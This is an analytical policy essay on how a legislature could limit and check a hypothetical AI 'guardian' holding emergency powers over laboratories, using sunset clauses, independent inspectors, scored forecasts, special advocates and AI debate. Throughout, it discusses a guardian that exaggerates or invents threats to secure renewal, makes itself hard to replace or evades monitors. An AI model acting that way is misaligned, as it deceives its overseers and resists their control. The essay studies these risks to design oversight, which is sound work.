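An independent report may still have little effect. In 2012 Australia's Independent National Security Legislation Monitor, Bret Walker, reviewed the powers of the domestic intelligence agency, ASIO, to question people under compulsion and detain them for up to a week. He found no situation, real or hypothetical, that required the detention power. *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* (Blackbourn and McGarrity, 2016) reports that he also made nine recommendations on the questioning power, six of which would have restricted it. Parliament adopted one of those six, along with two that made the power more effective or extended the offences attached to it. In 2014 it ordered a new Monitor to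 review the same powers again, and a parliamentary committee to review them after that. Blackbourn and McGarrity suspect that members wanted several conflicting reports to choose from. The conflict in Syria and Iraq had changed the threat, which may have been a more innocent reason for the new reviews, but Parliament still had no answer to Walker's finding on detention.

The mandate could require one report per term and a written reply from the assembly to each of the report's findings. It should also guarantee time for debate. A British committee spent 32 minutes deciding whether to renew the 2011 law for five years. South Africa requires a public debate, but its provision on extensions sets no minimum length. A drafter could add a minimum of, say, three sitting days.

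### What stops on the expiry date

Constitutions usually specify how an emergency begins in much more detail than how it ends. In *Permanent Emergency*, Johnson calls this the "exit problem" and argues that it explains more about long emergencies than politicians' lack of will does. One of Johnson's examples is France, where the 2017 law that replaced the state of emergency made several of its measures permanent, including warrantless restrictions on people's movement and the power to close places of worship.

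The example mandate should therefore list what ends when it expires. The guardian's right to enter and halt laboratories should end at midnight on the expiry date. Its existing orders should end too, or they could outlast the mandate, as the surveillance directives did after the 2026 lapse. Reopening every closed laboratory at once might be dangerous, so the mandate could keep each closure in force for 14 days while human inspectors decide whether to confirm it. Molloy and colleagues recommend transitional provisions of this kind for matters still pending when a law expires.

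Sensors are harder to deal with, because a guardian that keeps its cameras in laboratories and its access to suppliers' records still holds much of what made it powerful. It will also be the best-informed witness when the assembly considers a new grant. The assembly should transfer the sensors to human inspectors or have engineers disconnect them, and the data should go to an archive that the guardian cannot alter. Deleting the data would protect privacy better, but it would destroy the evidence needed to find out whether the guardian had told the truth. It may be impossible to confirm that an AI has erased everything it learned, so the drafter should assume that it will remember some of it.

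Letting the powers lapse is realistic only if someone else can take over the work. Human inspectors should therefore keep visiting some laboratories throughout the term, even if the guardian does it better and more cheaply. The mandate should also forbid other laws from depending on it, because Israel's government used that dependence as a reason to prolong its state of emergency.

Johnson notes that Germany's constitution has four separate kinds of emergency, each with its own requirements, rather than one general state of emergency. This limits the effect of any one declaration. A guardian that also watched for hostile AI could likewise have a separate mandate for that danger, so that a real threat in one field would not renew its powers in the other.

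### An end that nobody can extend

The drafter could also set a fixed end date with no renewal, as with the 200-year limit on Goertzel's AI nanny and the six-month terms of Roman dictators. With no renewal decision to influence, the guardian could not change the date by reporting more threats.

A fixed end date may fall during a real emergency. Suppose the emergency has a 20% chance of ending each year. A five-year term would end too early about a third of the time. A ten-year term would end too early only 11% of the time, but on average the guardian would hold its powers needlessly for more than five of the ten years. Longer terms are less likely to end too early but lead to more needless rule, and a 200-year term would make needless rule almost certain unless the danger were nearly permanent.

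Scotland used both kinds of limit during the Covid-19 pandemic. According to Molloy, most of its emergency law lasted six months, and members could extend it twice, by six months each time, up to a limit of 18 months. The example mandate could similarly allow renewal every year for up to five years. The assembly could then end needless powers early, and a guardian that won every review would still lose its powers on a known date.

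The limit could apply to the guardian rather than to the powers. After five years the assembly could give them to human inspectors or to a different AI, as the LessWrong commenter suggested in proposing to elect a new model. In its last year, the outgoing guardian would have less to gain from exaggerating the danger, since it could not be reappointed. It would still have a reason to exaggerate if it cared about its successor's powers, which is likely if the successor is a newer version of itself. An alarmist guardian would exaggerate as much as ever, because it believes what it reports.

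Despite a fixed end date, the guardian could spend its last years making itself hard to replace, or arguing for a new mandate that would begin the day after the old one ended. A legislature can usually repeal its own limits, so even an "absolute" limit lasts only as long as later members keep it.

### Whether expiry dates make extreme powers easier to grant

Some critics think expiry dates do harm. Blackbourn and McGarrity argue that the one on ASIO's special powers served only as a "spoonful of sugar" that made them acceptable to the opposition. The government's 2002 bill would have applied to children as young as ten and allowed indefinite detention in successive two-day periods. Parliament removed the worst of this after long debate, but both main parties supported the result only once it included a three-year expiry date. When the three years ended, a parliamentary committee recommended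 renewal for five years and Parliament chose ten. In 2014 it moved the date again, to September 2018, before the scheduled review.

The legal scholar Emily Berman makes a related argument about American counter-terrorism laws. She argues that legislators grant more power when they know it is temporary, because they look for a quick solution to the immediate danger and stop asking what balance between security and liberty they want in the long run. Lauenroth replies that this mistakes a correlation for a cause. Legislatures overreact after attacks whether or not they set expiry dates, and the authorisations of 2001 and 2002 were broad even though they were permanent. On this view, an expiry date is a sign that legislators suspect they are overreacting.

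Lauenroth's examples show that legislatures can overreach without an expiry date, but they don't rule out that an expiry date can win votes for an extreme power, as it apparently did in Australia. It is hard to say what would have happened there without one. The government might have dropped the detention power, or it might have passed the same powers permanently with a few more concessions.

The other dispute is whether reviews are worth having when legislatures nearly always renew. Lauenroth points to the debate over Section 702. The legal website Lawfare published five articles with "Section 702" in the title in 2018, just after a renewal, and 27 in 2023, when the next one was due. In 2023 the government also declassified more documents about the programme than ever before, and the 2024 renewal added new limits on the FBI's searches. The administration's secrecy in 2026 weakens the claim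 that an approaching expiry date makes governments more open, but the 2024 limits did give the surveillance court rules to enforce.

Molloy and colleagues quote the political scientist John Finn, who judges expiry dates by whether they produce information and serious deliberation, rather than by the number of repeals. In his view, a legislature that has both may rightly renew. Molloy and colleagues blame poor results on the reviews, not the dates. But critics could answer that expiry dates and poor reviews go together in practice, since legislators accept a power because it has an expiry date and then neglect the review.

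An expiry date would probably do even more to win support for a guardian's powers. Many people who would never give an AI permanent authority over laboratories might accept it for a year. If each annual vote then had a 95% chance of passing, the one-year mandate would last 20 years on average. Before the first grant, the drafter could therefore have members vote on whether they would give the guardian the same powers for 20 years. Those who would refuse should say which of the mandate's terms they expect to end the powers sooner.

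## Getting evidence the guardian did not produce

If the testers, courts and biologists named in the mandate get their information from the guardian, even at second hand, the assembly is still relying on the guardian's own assessment.

### What makes a source independent

A source is independent of the guardian if it could still be right when the guardian is wrong. That depends on its sensors, its analysts, who controls it and what it stands to gain.

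A sensor here is anything that first registers a fact, such as a camera, a blood sample, an informant or a supplier's sales ledger. The guardian can alter, withhold or misread whatever passes through its own sensors. Separate analysts matter because people who adopt the guardian's definition of an attempt will repeat an alarmist guardian's mistakes, even with good data. Control means the power to hire, pay, dismiss and publish. Inspectors who know that the guardian's supporters can close their office may soften their reports without anyone asking them to.

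| Possible source | Own sensors? | Own analysts? | Who controls it | What it stands to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human inspectors who choose which laboratories to visit | Yes | Yes | The assembly | They get the work back if the powers lapse |
| Scientists who review the guardian's case files | No | Yes | The academies that choose them | Little either way |
| Companies that sell DNA and equipment | Yes | Yes | Their owners | Fewer inspections of their customers if the powers lapse |
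| A foreign intelligence service | Yes | Yes | Its own government | Depends on that government's interests |
| A second AI that reads the guardian's feed | No | Partly | Whoever runs it | Depends on its training |

Several of these sources would benefit from a lapse. The assembly need not reject them for that, but it should give more weight to reports that go against the source's interest. If an inspector hopes to get her old job back when the powers lapse, her report that the emergency persists is more convincing than a neutral observer's, and her report that it has ended is less convincing.

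### Ten agencies and one feed

Suppose that ten government agencies subscribe to the guardian's data feed, and each tells the assembly that the emergency persists. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Ineliminable Anchor* why these reports may amount to one source. They argue that to tell whether an AI system is still pursuing its authorised goal, an overseer needs "reference information", something trustworthy to compare the system's behaviour with, such as reliable labels or an authenticated identity. They call the point where this information enters the system an anchor.

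In the proof, two runs of a system leave identical internal records, although the system kept to its goal in one and drifted from it in the other. A monitor that reads only the record receives the same input both times, so it must give the same verdict, which will be wrong for one of the runs. Adding monitors that read the same record cannot help. The paper compares this to checking a scientific reference. An invented reference can have authors, a title, a journal and a year just as a real one does, and only a search of the literature will reveal which it is. The paper cites an audit which found that early in 2026 about one biomedical paper in 277 cited a work that did not exist.

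The proof concerns drift from a goal, but it relies only on the two records being identical, so it also applies to threat assessments. A guardian could stop eleven real attempts to make a pathogen in one year, invent eleven in another, and produce the same feed both times. Ten agencies that read the feed would then report the same thing in both years.

Li and colleagues also show that extra information can settle such a case only if it differs between the two situations. The assembly can therefore ask of any source it is offered whether its evidence would look different if the guardian had made up the attempts. Suppliers' sales records would look different, because nobody would have bought the equipment, but a newspaper article based on the guardian's press release would look the same.

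The paper adds that someone has to show, for each system, that two such indistinguishable cases could really occur. They may not occur with an alarmist guardian, because its files are truthful and ten agencies are more likely than one to notice that it has mislabelled some vaccine projects.

### What an outside source would change

Suppose the assembly pays for human inspectors who choose their own laboratories. They report "persists" in 90% of the years when the emergency persists and in 20% of the years when it has ended, and their mistakes are unrelated to the guardian's. The guardian has already reported "persists", which has raised the members' probability that the emergency persists from 30% to 32%, or odds of 33 to 70.

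If the inspectors agree, the likelihood ratio is 90/20, or 4.5, which raises the odds to 148.5 to 70 and the probability to 68%. If they disagree, the ratio is 10/80, or 1/8, and the probability falls to 5.6%. The table covers the 92.7% of years in which the guardian reports "persists".

| In 100 years | Emergency persists | Emergency has ended | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors agree with the guardian | 26.7 | 12.6 | 39.3 |
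| Inspectors disagree | 3.0 | 50.4 | 53.4 |

The inspectors supply nearly all the information. Their report that the emergency persists would by itself raise the probability of an emergency from 30% to 66%, and the guardian's report adds only two points. An assembly that followed the inspectors alone would decide correctly in 83 years out of 100. If it weighed both reports and renewed whenever the probability was at least 50%, it would decide correctly in 84. The extra year comes from the rare occasions when the guardian reports that the emergency is over.

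These figures depend on the inspectors' mistakes being unrelated to the guardian's. Suppose the inspectors get many of their leads from the guardian and so repeat 60% of its false alarms, instead of 20%. Their agreement would then raise the probability from 32% to only 41%, and an assembly with a 50% bar would let the powers lapse. Their agreement can raise the probability to 50% only if they repeat no more than about 42% of the guardian's false alarms.

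A second AI could easily exceed that figure. Even with its own sensors, it might come from the same company as the guardian or have learned biology from the same databases. If its developers trained it partly on the guardian's past reports, it may have learned to report weapons projects where the guardian does. Their agreement would prove little until the assembly had measured how often the two make the same mistake.

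Li and colleagues would automate routine checks once somebody has validated them, while people keep the authority to set and revise the standard. They also cite experiments in which a weaker, trusted model and a limited number of human audits made a stronger, untrusted model safer. So a less capable AI with different training data, reading suppliers' ledgers that the guardian never handles, might serve the assembly better than a more capable one that reads the guardian's feed.

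### The 54 successes of American telephone surveillance

Under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the US National Security Agency (NSA) collected the numbers, times and durations of nearly all the calls that some American telephone companies handled, but not what people said. After the contractor Edward Snowden exposed the programme in June 2013, the agency's director, General Keith Alexander, defended it by citing a count of its successes.

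NSA chief Alexander first said that surveillance had foiled "dozens" of attacks, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA surveillance foiled 'dozens' of terror plots, agency chief says* (2013). Within a week, he told Congress that telephone and internet surveillance together had prevented more than 50 plots worldwide, as Simeone (2013) reported for the Defense Department in *NSA Chief*. He then broke the total down into 42 disrupted plots and 12 people who had given terrorists material support, according to the Daily Herald's *Surveillance prevented 54 terror cases, NSA says*. Only 13 of the 54 cases had any connection to the United States.

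In October Senator Patrick Leahy questioned Alexander about the figure. According to the transcript in emptywheel's *The Scandal of Lying about “Thwarted” “Plots” Started 4 Years Ago*, he agreed that the 54 cases were not all plots. The Washington Times (2013) reported that he conceded the telephone database had foiled one plot, or perhaps two.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency within the executive branch, published the fullest check in January 2014, in its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215*. Its members received classified briefings and documents, and examined the cases on the government's list. Only 12 of the 54 cases involved the telephone records. For each of the 12, the board asked what the records had added and whether investigators could have got the same result by less intrusive means.

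In five of the 12 cases, the records showed only that a foreign plot had no American connection. In six, they largely repeated what the FBI had found on its own. Officials often cited one of those six, the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The NSA had discovered that plot by intercepting emails to an Al Qaeda courier, and the telephone records later supplied a number for a conspirator the FBI already knew about.

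In the last case the records did help to identify Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego man who had sent money to the Somali group Al Shabaab. But the FBI had investigated him before, and his number was already linked to its open investigations. The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome.

The board collected no intelligence of its own, and most of what it knew about the 12 cases came from the agencies it was checking. It could still test the NSA's claims against the FBI's files, because the FBI had pursued the same suspects with its own subpoenas, surveillance and informants. If the guardian were the only body that investigated laboratories, a board with the same access and diligence would have no outside files to compare with the guardian's.

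Some officials told the board that the programme was like a burglar alarm or fire insurance, valuable even if nothing had yet triggered it. The board replied that the programme had given no warning of the subway plot, the failed bombing of an airliner on Christmas Day or the failed car bomb in Times Square. A guardian's supporters could make the same argument after a quiet year, and the assembly could answer it only if somebody had attempted an attack that the guardian missed.

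The check came late. The surveillance court first approved the programme in 2006 and renewed it about every 90 days, usually after hearing only from the government. Congress twice postponed the expiry of Section 215 before ending the bulk collection in 2015. The oversight board existed in law throughout, but all its seats were empty from January 2008 to August 2012, and its chairman took office only a week before the first news reports. A mandate that requires an outside reviewer should therefore say what happens if nobody fills the post. The simplest rule is that no renewal is valid while the post is empty.

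### Analysts who work for the power-holder

In March 2025 President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 law that lets a president remove an enemy country's citizens during a war, invasion or "predatory incursion". He used it against members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. In his proclamation, he said the gang was acting at the direction of Nicolás Maduro's government. The law would hardly apply without that link to a foreign government.

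The National Intelligence Council, which combines the views of 18 American intelligence organisations, had already reached a different conclusion in February. After the press reported this, Joe Kent, chief of staff to the intelligence director Tulsi Gabbard, asked for a new assessment. Savage, Barnes and Haberman quote his email of 3 April, which called for rewriting "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard and the president. CSIS's *What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request* also allows for an innocent explanation, that Kent wanted the analysts to consider new interviews with detained migrants that had come in since February.

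The second memo, the National Intelligence Council's *Venezuela* (2025), dated 7 April, reached much the same conclusion. FactCheck.org's *Intelligence Memo Undercuts Trump's Immigration Argument* quotes the memo's main judgement that the Maduro government "probably does not have a policy of cooperating" with the gang and was not directing its operations in the United States. Among other reasons, the analysts noted that Venezuelan forces had fought the gang for years, and that directing it would have required coordination and money that American agencies would probably have detected.

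The FBI agreed with this in general but thought that some Venezuelan officials were helping gang members migrate and using them as proxies abroad. Its evidence came partly from detained migrants, and most of the other agencies discounted it because detainees might invent stories to win leniency. An official in Gabbard's office told FactCheck.org that the FBI's evidence was the most accurate, since the bureau worked on the gang inside the United States and the other agencies had spent little effort on it. CSIS suggests that the FBI may have dissented because agencies tend to overvalue the intelligence they collect themselves. The assembly should expect its own inspectors to overvalue their findings in the same way.

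Here the agencies had separate sensors and analysts but no protection from the power-holder. The government released a redacted memo on 5 May, after a request under the Freedom of Information Act. About a week later, AP reported, Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office said they had opposed Trump but gave no examples. It also announced that the council would move from the CIA to buildings under the director's control. New administrations often replace senior officials, so the timing does not prove that she dismissed them because of the memo, but the analysts who write the next assessment will remember the dismissals.

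The memo did not settle the legal dispute either. In ACLU's *Petitioners-Appellants’ Opposed Motion for Leave to Supplement the Record* (2025), lawyers for Venezuelan detainees asked an appeals court to add it to the evidence. In September 2025 a panel of that court ruled against the proclamation, mainly because the gang's activities did not amount to an invasion or predatory incursion. The full court set that ruling aside, and in August 2026 it dismissed the case as moot because the government had removed the three named detainees under ordinary immigration law (Law&Crime, *5th Circuit declines to rule on Trump's claimed Alien Enemies Act powers*). The law professor Steve Vladeck, who also describes the outcome, adds that as far as anyone outside the government can tell, nobody has been removed under the Alien Enemies Act since 15 March 2025.

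So the courts largely stopped the use of the power without deciding whether the president's factual claim was true. An assembly that must answer each of the reviewer's findings in writing could not avoid that question so easily. The mandate should also bar the guardian's operators, and any official who supports renewal, from dismissing the reviewer during the term.

### Caveats lost before publication

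The FBI's dissent reached the public with the rest of the memo. According to CSIS, American agencies learned to encourage such dissents partly from their failure over Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Part of the problem in that case, too, was what the public received.

In early October 2002 the agencies completed a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not accept that Iraq was pursuing a full effort to build nuclear weapons. The Energy Department, which employed the government's enrichment experts, doubted that the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were meant for enriching uranium. Air Force intelligence doubted that Iraq was developing its drones mainly to deliver biological agents.

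A few days later the CIA published an unclassified version. It left out many phrases such as "we judge", which had marked conclusions as opinions, and an admission that analysts had little specific information about Iraq's chemical stockpile. It mentioned the disagreement about the tubes but did not name the agencies that dissented, so readers could not tell that the enrichment experts were among them. Congress authorised the use of force the following week. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles, and in 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public.

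Members of Congress could have read the classified estimate, so the shortened version misled mainly voters and those members who relied on it. The assembly's reviewer could mislead people in the same way, even with nothing hidden from the members, if an aide turned a 68% probability into "the inspectors confirm that the emergency persists". The reviewer should therefore write the public summary, give the probability as a number and name anyone who dissents.

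### Where AI developers stand

AI companies already supply much of the evidence about how capable and dangerous their systems are. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic disclosed that it had used its own models to produce the ratings behind this estimate.

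That disclosure helps readers discount the figure, but none of the four elements of independence is present. The data came from the company's records, its models rated the tasks, and it decided what to publish. Its interest in the result is unclear, since a high figure might impress investors and alarm regulators. Readers could learn more if people outside the company rated a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, though the company would still have supplied the tasks.

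In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to the plan, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match it. These evaluators would analyze the evidence separately and might see records that a company would never publish. But they would still depend on the company's logs unless they could run their own tests, and the company could remove them unless something stronger than a pledge protected their access.

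On 29 September 2026 six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. According to press reports at the time, it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. An external auditor is a separate analyst, but a company that dislikes the findings can leave the accord without breaking any law. Illinois's audit law removes that choice by making the audit a legal duty. Even then, the auditor's independence depends on who chooses and pays the auditor, whether the auditor can test the systems directly, and who may publish the results.

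### Whether outside collection is worse than the guardian's

A supporter of the guardian could object that all this replaces good evidence with bad, since the guardian watches every laboratory all year, while human inspectors visit a few. Li and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that seems to support the objection. It found that people working with AI did better than people alone but, on average, worse than whichever of the two was better alone. People missed some of the AI's errors and sometimes changed its correct answers to wrong ones.

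But a source can miss fewer emergencies and still be less informative. The inspectors in the example miss 10% of real emergencies and the guardian misses 1%, yet the inspectors are much more useful because they raise far fewer false alarms. Even a poor source would help. If it reported "persists" in 70% of emergency years and 40% of the others, its agreement with the guardian would raise the probability of an emergency from 32% to 45%, and its disagreement would lower it to 19%. If three such sources made unrelated mistakes and all agreed with the guardian, the probability would reach 72%. The experimenters in the meta-analysis also knew the right answers, so they could tell whether the person or the AI was better. The assembly doesn't know whether the guardian is the better judge, and outside evidence is one of the few ways to find out.

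The objection is partly right, because relying on inspectors would sometimes let the powers lapse during a real emergency. In three years out of a hundred, the inspectors would wrongly contradict a correct warning from the guardian, and an assembly that used a 50% bar would let the powers lapse. If the assembly instead renewed whenever the guardian told it to, the powers would lapse during an emergency in only about one year in 300, but it would renew needlessly in 63 years out of a hundred instead of about 13.

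Having outsiders collect evidence could also be dangerous. Inspectors handle samples and learn which laboratories have weak locks, and each additional person with a list of those laboratories could leak or sell it. Some of this risk is avoidable. Testers who place disguised orders for DNA can cancel them once the supplier has agreed to ship, so nothing dangerous is sent. No inspector needs the whole list, and members can read sensitive findings in a secure room.

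The oversight board's experience with the telephone records is mildly encouraging. It studied secret programmes and still published a detailed report, and it said the changes required by the government's classification review did not affect its analysis. But telephone records are much less dangerous than pathogens, and a leak from a laboratory inspection could do irreparable harm.

Human inspectors can also collect evidence at the laboratories the guardian stops. Suppose the guardian may order a laboratory to stop work but may not enter until a coin toss, held after the order, decides whether inspectors go in first. If the guardian had invented four of the eleven attempts it reported, the chance that inspectors would have gone first to none of the four would be one in sixteen. The halt would be as quick as before, but people in the laboratory might destroy evidence while they waited, so the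 inspectors would have to be close by. The scheme would also fail if the guardian could plant evidence before it gave the order, which is a reason to keep its machines out of laboratories until then.

These inspectors would need regular practice. Li and colleagues cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who called it an irony of automation that it takes away operators' routine work and leaves them with the hardest cases, which they are then less prepared to handle. Inspectors who went out only when the guardian stopped something would see few laboratories a year, nearly all of them suspicious. They should also visit ordinary laboratories, including some the guardian has cleared, so that they know what careless but harmless paperwork looks like.

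## Testing assessments that outsiders cannot confirm

Human inspectors can revisit a laboratory, but they can't redo an inference that the guardian drew from millions of purchases and messages. When a threat assessment rests on such inferences, the assembly can still test the guardian's reliability. It can score the guardian's recorded forecasts, appoint someone to argue against its assessment, and mix cases with known answers into the guardian's work. It can also suspend some of the guardian's powers and watch the results, which is the riskiest method but the only one of these that directly tests whether the threat is real.

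### Forecasts recorded in advance

Suppose the guardian must record its probabilities for events that other people will later observe, such as whether a court will convict a particular suspect or whether human inspectors will find an undeclared pathogen at a particular laboratory. Over a year it gives 20 such events a probability of 90% each, and six of them happen.

The usual way to grade such a record is the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, traces it to work by Brier in 1950. The score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where an event that happens counts as 1 and one that doesn't counts as 0, so a lower score is better. The guardian's 90% forecasts give a squared gap of 0.81 for each of the 14 events that did not happen and 0.01 for each of the six that did, for an average of 0.57. Forecasting 30% every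 time would have scored 0.21.

If 90% had been the right probability for each event, and the events were independent, the chance of six or fewer happening would be less than one in a billion. The record would therefore show that the guardian exaggerates on questions like these, intentionally or not. The assembly could treat the guardian's next 90% forecast as closer to 30%. This is probably the best use of scoring, because it corrects for an alarmist guardian without anyone having to understand its reasoning.

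The person who always says 30% has the average right but cannot tell which events will happen. A guardian that gave 80% to the six events that happened and 10% to the other 14 would score 0.02. Only a score well below 0.21 shows that the guardian has information the assembly lacks. Even then, the record covers only convictions and inspections. It leaves out the question the assembly votes on, because nobody may ever learn for certain whether the emergency persisted in a given year. A guardian could therefore forecast every conviction and inspection accurately and still exaggerate the emergency.

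Scoring is also meant to reward honesty. A forecaster who believes the probability is 30% gets the best expected score by saying 30%. Saying 90% worsens the expected score by 0.6 squared, or 0.36. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper". But the rule works only on forecasters who care about nothing except the score. If renewal is worth more than 0.36 points to the guardian, it will say 90% anyway. If the assembly renews on a forecast of 50% or higher, the guardian can say 50% instead, which worsens its expected score by only 0.04.

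*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies forecasters who have a stake in the decision. In its example, a mayor must choose between the town park and a private banquet hall for a ceremony, and she asks the local weather forecaster, a relative of the hall's owner, about the chance of rain. Boutilier proposes adding a payment that cancels the forecaster's stake. If the forecaster gains 100 dollars whenever the mayor rents the hall, the mayor pays her 100 dollars for choosing the park, on top of the usual score, so she gains nothing by exaggerating the chance of rain. The mayor must know the size of the stake to guarantee an honest forecast.

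The assembly would have to guess what renewal is worth to the guardian. If its guess were too low by 0.04 points on the Brier scale, the guardian would gain by reporting 50% whenever it believed the probability was between 30% and 50%. If the guess were too low by 0.01, the guardian would gain by doing so only between 40% and 50%. If the guess were too high, the guardian would have a reason to understate the danger, which might be worse. Boutilier proves general limits on how far a forecaster's reports will stray from its beliefs, and suggests making the penalties steepest near the decision threshold, where a small lie can change the decision.

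For an AI, the payment would presumably be a reward during training, which works only if the guardian wants what its training rewarded. An assembly that suspects the guardian of deception has reason to doubt this. Scores are therefore more useful as a record for the assembly than as an incentive for the guardian.

Forecasts of danger are also hard to score because people act on them. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that when we ask an AI about future risks, we want self-defeating predictions. If the guardian forecasts a 90% chance that a laboratory will make a pathogen and closes the laboratory the same day, no pathogen appears, and the guardian receives a squared-error penalty of 0.81 even though its warning was correct.

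Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed a way round this for an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. Occasionally, at random, nobody sees the oracle's answer, and an automatic system later scores it against the outcome. The rest of the time people read the answer, but only after the oracle has shut down with a score of zero. Since only unread answers can score points, the oracle gains nothing by choosing an answer for its effect on readers. In a small experiment, a neural network predicted the profits of 26 invented companies whose results depended partly on what it announced. For example, a company on course for a profit of 6 would make 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on published ones, because it had learned to predict what would happen if nobody heard the prediction. A threat assessment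 needs this kind of prediction, since the assembly wants to know how bad things would be if nobody acted.

In a version for the example mandate, a system might forecast the chance of finding a pathogen at each of 200 laboratories. A lottery would pick ten forecasts that nobody reads, and inspectors would visit those ten laboratories on their normal schedule. Their findings would be used to score the forecasts. Armstrong and O'Rourke add two conditions. Somebody must be able to measure the outcome. Also, when the first oracle's answer goes unread, nobody may put the same question to a second oracle, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second's answer. The ten laboratories would also be without the guardian's protection until the inspectors arrived. The guardian doesn't fit the design, since it acts all year and still has the goal of renewal after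 it has answered. A separate system that only makes forecasts would fit better.

### Lawyers who contest secret evidence

Forecasts can't settle claims about the past, such as the claim that the guardian stopped eleven attempts last year. Someone with a motive to find mistakes has to go through the files. Since 1997, British law has provided for such a person when the government relies on evidence it will not show the other side.

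The High Court judgment in *Al-Libi v Home Office* (Chamberlain, 2026) explains the "closed material procedure", in which the court may base its decision on material that one party never sees. A special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, sees the material, contests the government's reasons for secrecy and argues the excluded party's case, but does not take instructions from that party. This is a handicap because the excluded party is the person most likely to know an innocent explanation, but cannot see what needs explaining.

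The most important test of the British system came in the Belmarsh case. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Parliament allowed the home secretary to detain foreign terrorist suspects indefinitely if he could not deport them. This required the government to suspend part of the European Convention on Human Rights, which it may do only in a "public emergency threatening the life of the nation". Nine suspects, most of them held in Belmarsh prison, argued that there was no such emergency. According to the House of Lords' *A and others v. Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004), a specialist commission had read the secret evidence and found that there was. Nobody asked the Court of Appeal to read that evidence, and the Attorney General declined to have the law lords, then the country's highest court, read it. Special advocates were available at the final hearing, but the court did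 not call on them.

*A. and Others v. the United Kingdom*, a later judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, recounts that the law lords let the finding of an emergency stand by eight votes to one, with two of the eight hesitating considerably. Lord Bingham, who agreed "not without misgiving", thought that predicting what people around the world might do was a political judgement that deserved great weight. He wrote that it would have been irresponsible not to err on the side of safety. Yet a parliamentary committee had reported that the home secretary had shown it no evidence of an emergency. The dissenter, Lord Hoffmann, accepted that there was credible evidence of terrorist plots, despite the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons, but denied that such plots could threaten the life of the nation. Eight judges deferred to those who had seen the secret evidence, and the ninth disagreed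 about what counts as an emergency, so nobody on the highest court tested that evidence.

The court still ruled against the detention power, for a reason it could check without seeing secret evidence. The power applied only to foreigners, although the government also suspected British citizens and was dealing with them by other means. Lord Nicholls found it difficult to see how the circumstances could be extreme enough to justify indefinite detention if lesser steps sufficed for citizens. An assembly could likewise compare the guardian's account of the danger with the guardian's conduct. If the guardian describes two laboratories as equally dangerous but closes only one, it owes the assembly an explanation, and members can ask for one without following its analysis of purchases.

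Special advocates can do little without support and independence. In some of the first cases, detainees refused to take part because the law officers who appointed the advocates also advised the ministers who had ordered the detention. After a parliamentary inquiry in 2005, excluded parties began choosing their own advocates, and from 2006 a support office handled the secret papers. That office is part of the government's legal department, but the Supreme Court accepted in 2011 that it was separate enough from the lawyers on the other side. UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024) reports that 25 special advocates, most of those in practice, refused new appointments in April 2024 because the government was not giving them the support they needed. Law Gazette reported that the government's reply on 29 May did little to satisfy them.

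In January 2026 the separation failed. Rachel Toney was a special advocate for a Guantanamo Bay detainee who accuses British intelligence agencies of complicity in his torture. She had kept secret files from an earlier, similar case and used them to argue that the agencies should search more widely for documents. Chamberlain ruled in her favour in December. Intelligence agency lawyers pressed for the files' return. On 20 January, while she was out, officials removed papers from the safe in her chambers and deleted notes from her laptop. According to Solicitors Journal's *Al-Uzaybi v Home Office*, the group included a member of the opposing legal team, and lawyers at the agencies considered reporting her to her professional regulator. Chamberlain did not call the entry unlawful, because staff at the chambers had let the officials in. He held that Toney should have asked permission to use the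 old files, though he would have given it. But he criticised the accusation of impropriety against her, the opposing team's part in opening her safe, and the official claim that her notes belonged to the government.

The assembly could appoint a similar advocate to argue every year that the guardian's emergency is over. This advocate should see the guardian's files, keep notes where neither the guardian nor its operators can reach them, and be free to ask a closed laboratory for its account, which special advocates cannot easily do with their clients. Suppose the advocate discredits 60% of the guardian's false reports that the emergency persists and 5% of its true ones. Given the guardian's earlier rates, a report that survived the challenge would raise the probability that the emergency persists from 30% to 53%, while an unchallenged report would raise it only to 32%. If the advocate rarely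 discredits false reports, a report's survival is weak evidence that the emergency persists. The assembly therefore needs to know how often challenges have succeeded, and should be as worried by an advocate who has never won one as by a reviewer who has never refused a renewal.

### Debates between AI systems

A human advocate may not be able to follow the guardian's evidence any better than the members can. In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question before a human judge. The judge would not need to work out the answer alone, because each system would have a reason to expose the other's errors. They assumed that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one.

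Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which one AI argues for one answer and the judge can question only that AI. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which researchers had the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were less accurate with a consultant than with a debate, and many of the human judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. A guardian that reports to the assembly without an opponent is in the consultant's position.

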